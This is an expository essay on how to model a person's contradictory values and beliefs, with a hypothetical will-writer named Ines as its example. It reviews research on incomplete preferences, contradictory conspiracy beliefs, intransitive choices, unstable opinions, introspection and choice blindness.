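A contradiction appears if the modeller adds a rule that anyone who wants the opposite of something doesn't want the thing itself. The model then contains both "Ines wants the charity to inherit" and "Ines doesn't want the charity to inherit". In ordinary logic, any claim follows from a contradiction, including that she wants to burn down the hospice. Dropping the extra rule removes the contradiction without changing ordinary logic.

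A modeller who wants to keep the rule can use a paraconsistent logic, which blocks the inference from "this or that" and "not this" to "that". The model could then record both that Ines prefers K to A and that she prefers A to K, and so include her whole cycle of preferences without implying anything about arson. It might describe her feelings more faithfully than the set does, but it wouldn't help her surrogate, because the two preferences require different wills.

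### Trading and deciding without a full ranking

A crooked solicitor might also try to exploit incomplete preferences. Suppose the will names the charity with the extra $100. He offers to replace it with the hospice, and Ines may agree because she has no preference between the two. He then offers to replace the hospice with the charity without the $100, and she may agree for the same reason. If she accepts both changes, she ends up with something she likes less than what she had.

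The money pump for cyclic preferences worked because Ines strictly preferred each swap. Here she could refuse either swap without going against any preference. She can protect herself completely by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the charity with $100, for example, she won't accept the charity alone.

This protection restricts Ines's later choices. After the first swap, she has to act as if she preferred the hospice to the charity, although she has no such preference. Each option she turns down can add another restriction like this, so after enough offers she might behave as if she had a complete ranking. Her choices would then depend on the order of the offers, and a surrogate who wanted to continue her policy would need to know what she had refused.

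She must also decide whom to name. A common rule is to choose any option that no other available option beats. With the functions in the table, K beats H, so the rule excludes the hospice, and either K or A would be a rational choice. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) find that the small-improvement argument and its relatives need not threaten the possibility of rational choice. They suggest that these arguments create a problem only if the person's preferences are complete after all.

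The rule doesn't determine how to choose between K and A. Tossing a coin has an expected utility of 15 on both functions, so the rule doesn't rank it against either option, and it is no better than simply picking one. Marcus suggested that when two choices are morally acceptable, a person may decide by asking what kind of life she wants to lead. Ines can ask herself that, but a surrogate who asked it for her would be guessing. The surrogate could truthfully tell the family that Ines's values ruled out the hospice, but would have to take responsibility for the choice between K and A.

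### When a conflict is only a mistake

A modeller could use plural values to excuse any confusion in a person's preferences. Ines may hesitate between the hospice and the charity only because she has never read the charity's accounts. Recording the two as unranked would then treat her ignorance as a value. The modeller can check by giving her the missing information. If she then ranks the two, there was no conflict worth keeping, but if she is still torn, he has better grounds for keeping the conflict in the model.

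Some conflicts are also temporary. *Value incoherence precedes value change*, a study of children and adolescents in several countries, found that young people whose values fitted together badly tended to change them later. Ines is much older, and the samples were mostly Western, but the result is a reason to put a date on any model that preserves a conflict.

Moral errors are harder to detect than factual ones. Marino considers the objection that case consistency lets people justify anything, as long as they stand by the distinctions they draw. Someone might insist, for example, that lying is wrong on Tuesdays but acceptable on Wednesdays. She answers that every account of moral reasoning has to assume something about which differences matter, and that systematic theories do worse because they rely on a single standard. She adds that people have to argue for their distinctions, so absurd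 ones will rarely come up.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews isn't convinced. A person with a systematic morality would probably find that the rule about Tuesdays conflicted with her other commitments, which would give her a reason to drop it. Case consistency only requires her to apply the rule every Tuesday. A committed racist who discriminated consistently would also satisfy case consistency.

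Similarly, Ines can't use case consistency to determine whether distance is a good reason to pass over the charity. She violates it if she ignores distance when she donates to a flood appeal but relies on it when she writes her will, unless she can explain the difference.

### How far people accept contradiction

People also differ in how much their own contradictions bother them. *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026), by the psychologist Julie Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues, combined 139 studies with 23,629 participants in 28 countries. All the studies used the Dialectical Self Scale, a questionnaire about how much people see themselves as contradictory and changeable.

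*East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) reports the highest averages in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong. Several Latin American and European countries scored much lower, and many Western English-speaking countries were near the middle. Averages tended to be higher in countries with stronger Buddhist traditions or a history of rice farming. They were unrelated to collectivism and showed little sign of change over two decades.

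The ranking of countries is rough because many countries contributed only one or a few studies, most participants were urban university students, and little of the data came from Africa or South Asia. Spencer-Rodgers also stresses in UC Santa Barbara's *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change* that individuals differ greatly within every culture.

The scale doesn't measure inconsistency itself. Someone can agree that she is often happy and sad at once, or that she changes depending on who she is with, without holding two beliefs that can't both be true. Her answers may also depend on what she has just been thinking about. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* cites an experiment in which Chinese students abroad agreed with more such statements after writing about their time overseas than after thinking about their home town.

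The averages also don't show whether accepting a contradiction is wise, since people across a whole country could be too relaxed about their conflicts or too anxious to resolve them. But they are a reason for a modeller not to assume that everyone wants a consistent version of themselves. Even if Ines lived in Seoul, the solicitor would still have to ask her whether she wanted her conflict resolved.

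## Whether people hold contradictory beliefs or only give contradictory answers

The solicitor needs to know whether Ines has a conflict before he asks whether she wants it resolved. If contradictory answers are mostly slips, misreadings and jokes, a consistent model of a person is faithful, because it leaves out only noise. It leaves out something people believe if they believe both halves of a contradiction. Psychologists have collected contradictory answers for decades, but they have much less evidence that people hold contradictory beliefs.

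### Dead and alive

The best-known evidence came from research on belief in conspiracy theories. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012), in *Dead and Alive*, asked 137 British students how far they agreed with stories about the death of Princess Diana. The more students believed that she had faked her own death, the more they tended to believe that business enemies of the Fayed family had killed her (a correlation of 0.25). Among another 102 students, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was still alive also tended to believe more strongly that he had died before American forces raided his compound (0.21). The researchers thought that both stories appealed to people who believed the authorities were hiding something. Once they allowed for belief in a cover-up, the link between the two bin Laden beliefs disappeared.

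But a positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both stories. Suppose sixty people answer 1 to both stories on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7, and forty slightly less certain people answer 2 to both. The correlation is a perfect 1, although all hundred people reject both stories. Something similar may have happened in the Diana study, where average agreement that she faked her death was only 1.52.

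In *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023), van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues tested this explanation with 7,641 adults and 28 sets of conflicting theories. They also asked the participants whether they believed the official account of each event.

| Group | Average correlation between conflicting theories |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| People who believed the official account | 0.43 |
| People who rejected it | −0.13 |
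| People who rejected it, where one theory has someone dead and the other has them alive | −0.25 |

So the positive correlation came mostly from people who thought both theories were false. However, the negative correlations may slightly overstate how consistent conspiracy believers are. Someone who rejects the official account will usually favour some alternative, so selecting only such people lowers the correlation. Counting the people who agree with both theories is safer.

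Those counts depend heavily on which theories researchers choose. Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019), in *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, found that 48.4% of 252 Serbian students agreed with at least one conflicting pair. Most of these pairs were about where HIV was made, and someone could believe that laboratories in America and Europe had both made it. Only 2% agreed both that the former president Slobodan Milošević was murdered in prison and that he faked his death there, while 9% agreed with a similar pair about a paramilitary leader. The researchers interviewed 26 of the students who had agreed with conflicting theories. Some said they had meant each story as one possible version of events. Others cared about the central point, such as that the official story was false, and paid little attention to the details.

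A person can reasonably take several incompatible stories seriously, but can't reasonably think that more than one of them is more likely true than not. In *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?*, 34% of respondents rated as probably or definitely true both the claim that China had released the virus deliberately as a weapon and the claim that China had released it by accident.

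Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, turned this point into a measure. If someone gives one story a probability of 0.9 and an incompatible story 0.4, the total is 1.3, which is 0.3 over the limit of 1. They reanalysed eight studies with 8,590 participants and found that the strongest conspiracy believers had a 91% probability of exceeding the limit. This figure depends on converting ratings of agreement into probabilities. On a five-point scale spaced evenly from 0 to 1, "agree" becomes 0.75 and the midpoint becomes 0.5, so anyone who agrees with one story and ticks the midpoint for the other, perhaps meaning "no idea", counts as incoherent. But Miani and his co-authors also ran an experiment in which 469 people gave probabilities directly. They concluded that the incoherence came partly from weak attention to logic in general and partly from the appeal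 of conspiracy stories to people already inclined to believe them.

Some people who give contradictory answers in surveys may not mean them. For *Do people sincerely believe conspiracy theories that they endorse?*, Ross and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,044 Australians and included a theory they had made up about an army of raccoons. The made-up theory was endorsed by 10% of people, and 13% admitted at the end of the survey that they had answered insincerely. Two other theories clearly contradicted each other, one of which held that the coronavirus doesn't exist, and 7% of people endorsed both. According to Scimex's *An army of giant raccoons takes on the trolls*, this rose to 56% among those who endorsed the raccoon theory. That is 5.6% of the whole sample (56% of 10%), so about four in five of the people who endorsed both contradictory theories had also endorsed the raccoon theory. Williams,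 Marques and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 810 New Zealanders. People who endorsed the raccoon theory may have been joking or may have agreed carelessly, but either way we have little reason to think they believed both contradictory theories.

### Whales, mammals and hair

Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, looked for contradictions in ordinary general knowledge, where people have less reason to joke or signal which side they are on. They treated a contradiction as real only if the same person gave the inconsistent answers without a chance to learn anything in between, the answers were beliefs and not guesses, and the person acknowledged the inconsistency.

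In Sommer and Lombrozo's first experiment, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of three questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, then whether they are mammals, and then whether every mammal has hair. Anyone who answers "no, yes, yes" has contradicted themselves. About half the participants saw the questions in this order, and the rest saw them in reverse, so they had just thought about mammals when they reached the question about whales. People who saw the whale question first gave inconsistent answers 20.5% of the time, compared with 8% in the reverse order. Participants could also answer "I don't know", and Sommer and Lombrozo never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent, even when it clashed with the other two answers.

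The researchers then showed people all three of their answers and asked whether they wanted to change any. People with inconsistent answers were more likely to say yes. Of everyone who said yes, about 70% picked an answer that caused an inconsistency.

These people might have misunderstood a question instead of holding contradictory beliefs. The second experiment, with 274 people, therefore added sets with an ambiguous question. In one set, the questions were whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who answers "yes, no, yes" probably thought the first question was about kinds of duck, so she hasn't contradicted herself. Everyone answered one set of each type, and the researchers asked those who gave inconsistent answers what had gone wrong.

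| | Ordinary sets, such as whales | Ambiguous sets, such as ducks |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed how they had read the question | 56% | 87% |

The large difference in blame suggests that people could often tell a mistaken belief from a misreading. Yet even with the ordinary sets, more people blamed the question than blamed themselves. They may have been saving face, or they may have read "all mammals" loosely, as people often do. By Sommer and Lombrozo's strictest estimate, 8% of the sample gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them and blamed the answers rather than the question.

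The researchers call this a highly conservative estimate, but it may still include some people who never held contradictory beliefs. Suppose someone knows all three facts about whales but slips on one question in ten. She will answer "no, yes, yes" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, or about 8%. When she sees her answers, she will correct the slip and say her answer was wrong, just as someone who had believed that whales were hairless would. The researchers asked each question only once before showing people their answers, so they couldn't distinguish slips from false beliefs. Slips don't easily explain the first experiment, though, because people presumably slipped about equally often in both orders, but the order changed the rate of inconsistency from 8% to 20.5%.

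Someone who thinks people construct their preferences when asked might say that perhaps people had no belief about whale hair until the question came up, and then pictured a smooth grey animal and answered "no". Sommer and Lombrozo accept that their questions mostly reveal what people are disposed to think when asked, not thoughts they already had in mind. They reply that people have both conflicting dispositions within a very short time, with little chance to learn anything that would change them. This seems right as far as it goes. A modeller who wants to know what someone would say about whales needs to include both dispositions, whether or not they count as beliefs.

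### Why nobody notices

Sommer and Lombrozo think that large sets of beliefs are normally inconsistent, and that consistency, rather than inconsistency, needs explaining. They start from Cherniak's point that nobody could check all their beliefs against one another. On their account, people check only the beliefs they have in mind at the same time. Someone can believe for years that whales are hairless mammals and that all mammals have hair, because nothing has made her think of both beliefs at once.

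If even a small share of people's sets of related beliefs contain a contradiction, hardly anyone is consistent overall. If the chance of a contradiction is 8% per set and the sets are independent, a person has a less than 2% chance (0.92⁵⁰) of being consistent on fifty sets. The researchers chose sets likely to produce contradictions, so the usual rate is probably lower, but people also have far more than fifty sets.

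This explanation requires neither a motive for self-deception nor separate stores in memory. Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragments could explain their results, because a fragment about whales or mammals would contain all three beliefs, and fragments so small that each held one belief would explain nothing. Their argument works against fragments sorted by topic, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggested that people file beliefs by where they learned them. A child might learn at school that whales are mammals and see a smooth-skinned whale at an aquarium. To test that theory, researchers would need to know where people had learned each fact, or teach them the facts in different rooms.

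The experiments also don't show what happens when people care about the subject. People lose little by changing their minds about whale hair, and a reference book can settle the question. Ines said in a single conversation that every life counts the same and that family comes first. If these statements conflict, being able to recall both easily didn't lead her to revise either. The researchers' explanation predicts that bringing beliefs to mind together helps people notice a contradiction, but not that they will always know how to remove it.

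A faithful model of someone who contradicts herself about whales should say "no" if asked about whale hair first, and be more likely to say "yes" after the questions about mammals. When shown all three answers together, it should correct the first. A model with the contradiction already removed would answer correctly about whales but misrepresent how she answers.

### One ranking at a time

Apart from error and contradiction, a person's choices might seem inconsistent because their ranking of the options changes, even if it is consistent at every moment. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who lets a student propose two meeting places and then picks the nearer one. She teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day. Over a term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over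 the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle, although she ranks the three places consistently by distance on any given day.

This resembles the way Ines's family, need and years-of-life rankings produced a cycle when we pooled her answers over many conversations. But we can test whether varying between consistent rankings could explain someone's choices. Write P(K over H) for the share of occasions on which Ines picks K over H, and consider the sum

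P(K over H) + P(H over A) − P(K over A).

On any single occasion, each term is 1 if her ranking has that order and 0 if it doesn't. There are only six possible rankings:

| Ranking | K over H | H over A | K over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, H, A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K, A, H | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H, K, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H, A, K | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, K, H | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, H, K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

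The sum is always 0 or 1, so its average over any mixture of these rankings must lie between 0 and 1. Ines's cycle would give 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and the opposite cycle would give −1.

Suppose she picks K over H 70% of the time, H over A 70% of the time, and K over A only 30% of the time. The sum is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which is above 1, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce these choices. If the figures are 60%, 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and a mixture of consistent rankings could produce them. In both cases she usually picks K over H, H over A, and A over K, so a cycle in someone's usual choices doesn't by itself show that she ever had a cyclic preference.

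The reverse can also happen. A second academic picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His choices look more consistent than hers, but he can't always be choosing the nearest place. If he were, the first two probabilities minus the third could not exceed 1, and here 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

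Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to a 1969 experiment in which Tversky had reported cyclic choices between gambles. Tversky had picked eight people from a group of eighteen because they seemed prone to cycles, and each made every choice twenty times. Six of the eight people's choices fell outside the test's limits, but chance could readily explain five of those six results.

The researchers then ran their own version with eighteen students, whom they didn't select in this way. Each student chose repeatedly between gambles within each of three sets, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Two of the 54 resulting data sets broke the limits by a statistically significant amount. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect two or three false alarms among 54 even if every student always had a consistent ranking. The test was also reasonably sensitive,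 since it detected 77% of 1,000 simulated choosers whose true probabilities lay outside the limits.

However, both violations came from the same student, in the two sets with cash prizes. With eighteen participants, two false alarms in different sets would come from the same person only about one time in eighteen. That student may really have had cyclic preferences, or may have made errors of a kind the test doesn't allow for.

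A person can also pass the test without being consistent. If Ines had her cycle half the time and the opposite cycle the other half, her average sum would be (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, well within the limits, although she never had a consistent ranking. The researchers acknowledge that some mixture of cyclic preferences might fit their data too, but they prefer the simpler explanation. Looking at the pattern of answers within each session, as Birnbaum did, can reveal cases that don't show up in the averages. Alós-Ferrer and his colleagues, who also used response times, found a substantial proportion of cycles that they couldn't attribute to noise.

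Still, the evidence for the preference cycles Tversky reported is now weak. *Risky decision making* lists several later attempts to repeat his experiment, none of which reproduced them. A modeller doesn't need cyclic preferences to describe most people choosing between gambles like these, but may well need several rankings. A surrogate who has to sign a single will needs just one ranking.

### Opinions that change between interviews

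Political scientists have debated the same problem using answers given years apart. Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about thirteen in twenty people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance.

Converse used the three interviews to check whether people were changing their minds. Suppose answers two years apart correlate at 0.40. If people report their opinions accurately but those opinions drift, the correlation over four years should fall to about 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. If their opinions are fixed and only random error makes the answers differ, it should stay at 0.40, because waiting longer doesn't add error. Converse found that the four-year correlations were about as high as the two-year ones, so lasting changes of mind can't have been the main reason people's answers differed.

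He concluded that many people had "non-attitudes", meaning that they had no opinion but gave an answer to be polite or to get through the interview. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the results fitted well with a simple model in which some people's opinions never changed and everyone else answered at random.

In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the unstable answers to the questions. After correcting for measurement error, he found that people's underlying opinions were highly stable. The size of the errors also had little to do with people's education or interest in politics. If non-attitudes were the cause, we would expect uninterested people to make much larger errors.

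Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder took a different approach in 2008. They averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, so that errors on separate questions would partly cancel out. If one question has a reliability of 0.4, the average of ten equally good questions has a reliability of

(10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 4 / 4.6 = 0.87.

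In their surveys, stability rose steadily as they added questions and could approach that of party loyalty, one of the most stable political attitudes.

This is good evidence that many voters have a lasting general outlook, but weaker evidence that they have an opinion on each issue. Averaging raises the correlation even if many people have non-attitudes, because someone with no opinion on any of the ten questions will usually average near the middle, while someone with firm views may stay near one end. Averaging would also raise the correlation if, as Zaller and Feldman argue, people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, since these can differ each time and still lean to the same side.

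Averaging also hides conflicts between issues. A voter who wants to abolish one programme and double another can get the same score as someone who wants to leave both alone. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, describe a continuing dispute about which kind of voter is more typical of apparently moderate Americans. One group of researchers concluded that most hold centrist views on individual issues. Others attributed that conclusion to the statistical model used and argued that a mixture of strong opposing views is more common. Such a mixture shows weak constraint rather than contradiction, but a modeller who kept only the average would lose it.

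More recent panels, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly, give some support to both sides. In 2019 Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney looked at American and British surveys and found that opinions were stable mainly among people who knew which positions went with which party and agreed with their own party. They concluded that most of the instability was in the opinions themselves, and that only 20% to 40% of Americans held stable views on many issues. Their conclusion is closer to Converse's than to Achen's. In 2020 Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined 183 questions from a large American survey that interviewed people three times. Most of the changes didn't last, so they reflected measurement error or short-lived shifts more than lasting changes of mind.

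None of these panels shows that people held contradictory opinions at the same time. The problem for a modeller is that, for many people and many issues, the answer recorded in one interview may have changed by the next.

### Telling error, change and contradiction apart

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking each person sets of linked questions, such as three choices between charities or three facts about mammals. They would ask every question twice in each session, with unrelated questions in between, and repeat the sessions at least three times over several months. The order would vary at random, and a few invented claims would help identify people who weren't answering seriously.

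| What a person does | Most likely explanation | What a model should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Gives different answers to the same question within a session, in no regular pattern | Error | Her usual answer, and how often she departs from it |
| Agrees with herself within each session, then switches and stays switched | A change of mind | Her latest answer, with its date |
| Agrees with herself within each session, but switches back and forth between sessions | Several consistent views, or different reasons coming to mind | Each view, and what tends to bring it out |
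| Gives the same conflicting answers twice within a session, in session after session | A contradiction | Both sides of the conflict |

Asking twice in a session, as in Birnbaum's experiment, would help to separate slips from settled answers, which the whale experiments couldn't do. The researchers would need the unrelated questions to keep people from repeating their first answers from memory.

Researchers should show people their conflicting answers only after the last session, because seeing them earlier would prompt people to revise. They could then ask each person whether she had misread a question, made a mistake or meant both answers. Answering repeatedly might itself make people more consistent, because choosing changes preferences. Researchers could measure that effect by including a comparison group who answered only in the first and last sessions.

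Ines's solicitor asked her each question once, in one conversation, so he can't yet tell which row of the table describes her. He could start by asking all three again before she leaves his office.

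## How well people know what they value

When the solicitor repeats his three questions, he can also ask Ines why she gives each answer. Suppose his model of her puts family first, and she tells him that need matters more. He should correct the model if people know what they value. Otherwise, her remark is just more behaviour for the model to predict, like her choice of the charity over her children. Researchers who build AI simulations of people from interviews have the same problem.

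Her remark would be more useful if it came from *introspection*, a way of learning about her own mind that other people can't use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few people would call it introspection if you found out you were angry by seeing your face in a mirror.

### Four pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied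 it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by working out a plausible cause, rather than by observing the real one. A fine knit is a plausible reason for liking stockings, unlike their position on a table. On this account, people's explanations are right when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice.

In another of their experiments, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked it predicted almost the same effect as the readers reported, so Nisbett and Wilson saw no need to suppose that the readers had private knowledge of what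 had affected them.

Critics have attacked both the experiments and the conclusion. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They also argued that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect, and that the comparison with observers was confounded. Nisbett and Wilson had admitted that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had also deliberately looked for situations where people would be wrong, though they said their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

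Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have caused people's choices. People may have compared the stockings from left to right in a way that favoured the later pairs. If so, the interviewers asked about something that was only correlated with the real cause. This is a fair objection to the question about position, but the explanations people gave were still wrong, because the stockings were identical and nobody can have chosen the best knit.

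*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a newer criticism, argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper might know that she is comparing stockings and has chosen the fourth pair, but not know what caused her choice.

Experiments like these also can't easily show that any particular person is wrong. In one, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. On average, such cues doubled the share of students who gave the target word, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But out of every twenty students who gave the target word after a cue, about ten would have given it anyway. Those ten may have explained their answers correctly, and there is no way to tell from the experiment which ten they were.

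### Arguing for the opposite answer

The shoppers at least knew which stockings they had chosen. Later experiments tested whether people know which side of a moral question they have just taken. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard. The survey worked like a magic trick:

1. Each person rated twelve moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper.
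2. When the person folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off.
3. Underneath were the opposite statements, which now stood beside the person's own ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to.
4. The experimenter asked the person to read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three were reversed.

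Half of the participants rated general principles and the other half rated current issues. Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, which is higher than the miss rate for single statements because most people had two chances to miss one.

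Many then defended the view they had rejected. Three raters, who didn't know which answers had been reversed, read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Hall and colleagues call the failure to notice a reversed answer *choice blindness*.

People missed 31% of the reversals even when they had originally chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Embarrassment probably doesn't explain this, because anyone can say they ticked the wrong box, and people who noticed a reversal usually said something like that.

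In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether the new views lasted. They ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. A tablet moved some of the participants' answers to the other side of a 100-point scale, and they again accepted about half of the altered answers. Participants rated the same statements a few minutes later and again after about a week.

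| Share of answers on the opposite side from the original | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it (first experiment) | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the person accepted it (second experiment) | 67% | 47% |
| Not altered (first experiment) | 11% | 12% |
| Not altered (second experiment) | 13% | 17% |

The shift was larger when people had to give reasons for the altered answer. A week later, it was about 20 points for those who had explained the answers they accepted and about 10 for those who had only confirmed them.

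These figures may exaggerate the effect, because people were less confident of the altered answers they didn't correct, and might have changed their ratings of those more anyway. The tablet picked at random which answers to alter, so a fairer comparison includes the alterations people corrected. On that comparison, a single false report of what a person had said moved their later ratings by about 12 or 13 points within minutes, and had a modest lasting effect of 5 to 7 points after a week.

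### A mistake or a change of mind

Suppose the solicitor's notes wrongly record that Ines chose the charity over the hospice. When the solicitor reads this back to her, she explains that the charity saves more lives. She is wrong about what she chose on Monday, but she may now prefer the charity.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, distinguish two readings of such cases. On the "choice error" reading, Ines still prefers the hospice but mistakenly believes she chose the charity. On the "choice change" reading, that mistaken belief has made her prefer the charity. She reports her current preference correctly and is wrong only in thinking she had it all along. As we have seen, choosing can change later preferences, and on this reading a false belief about one's choice can change them too.

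Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett favour the "choice change" reading for at least some of the experiments, especially those on moral and political views. They think we should believe sincere reports unless we have good reason not to, and that a conflicting earlier answer isn't reason enough. They also point out that the new answers influence what people do next. In one experiment, people who had explained why they preferred a face they had in fact rejected tended to choose that face later.

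The results from Strandberg and colleagues support this reading only in part. A week later, people no longer took the new side on more than half of the altered answers they had accepted, so many of the changes must have been brief, if they were changes at all. Even an answer that stayed on the new side might not show a new preference. Someone may say she supports a policy simply because she believes she supported it last week. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their attitudes from what they think they said before. Researchers could learn more by asking people to give something up for the new view, for instance by donating to a campaign.

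On either reading, Ines's explanation is poor evidence of why she answered as she did on Monday, but if her preference has changed, the explanation is good evidence of what she wants now.

### Nine features of a home

The most favourable evidence about self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Across five studies, 723 people each made 100 choices, either between homes to rent or between films, and another 421 people were observers. A table described every option by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The homes were imaginary, but people who chose films had to watch the trailer for one of their picks. Afterwards, everyone who had made choices reported how much each feature had mattered to them and how they had combined the features.

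Morris and colleagues then inferred which weights and method best fit the choices. The method matters because people with the same priorities can make different choices by using different methods. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 1.0.

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
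| Multiply each score by its weight and add | 0.675 + 0.02 = 0.695 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | A |
| Use only the most important feature | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |
| Count every relevant feature equally | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | B |
| Add the weights of the features on which each home is better | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

Some of these shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods in all. Older studies assumed that everyone used the method in the first row, but only 40% of these participants did.

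For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together perfectly.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
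| Share who identified their whole method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People therefore knew their weights well, especially for homes. About half of those choosing homes relied on one feature, which is easy to report, but the others reported their weights nearly as accurately. Participants knew much less about their method, and between half and two-thirds of them got some part of it wrong.

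The observers took a version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson had used. Each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out the weights and the method. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned more money if they were accurate. Even so, the observers' average correlations were lower, at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, and they identified the whole method less often.

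This suggests that people know something about their choices that outsiders don't, though that knowledge might come from memory rather than introspection. Someone might remember, for example, that she has always hated small flats. Morris and colleagues doubt that memory explains the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled the chooser in age and other demographic traits also did no better.

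The results surprised specialists. Before seeing them, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics were the least accurate, with an average forecast of 0.32. The decision scientists were almost exactly right about method, predicting that 36% of people would identify it correctly.

People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire about how introspective they thought they were predicted it. So if Ines says that she knows herself well, the solicitor learns little about whether she does.

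The study's conditions may also have made people's reports more accurate. The researchers told people at the start to notice how they were choosing, and the table listed every feature they would later ask about. Real decisions rarely come with either. The study used the fitted model as the standard of accuracy, so it did not test whether a report can improve a model that already has a hundred choices to learn from. It does suggest that a report can replace many choices, which would be useful to the solicitor, who has only three.

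### What each experiment asked

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters asked people for different kinds of knowledge.

| What people had to know | Example | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| How much each listed feature had mattered in choices they had just made | Homes and films | Well for homes, moderately for films |
| What had caused a judgement | Stockings | Badly, when the cause was one they would not have thought of |
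| Which side they had taken a few minutes earlier | Moral and political surveys | They missed about half of the reversals |

One person could produce all three results. Ines may know that she gives family more weight than distance. She may also lean unknowingly towards whichever recipient the solicitor names last, and fail to notice when he reads back the wrong answer. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the features in their tables but didn't ask people whether the order had affected them. If they had, the answers might have been as inaccurate as the shoppers'.

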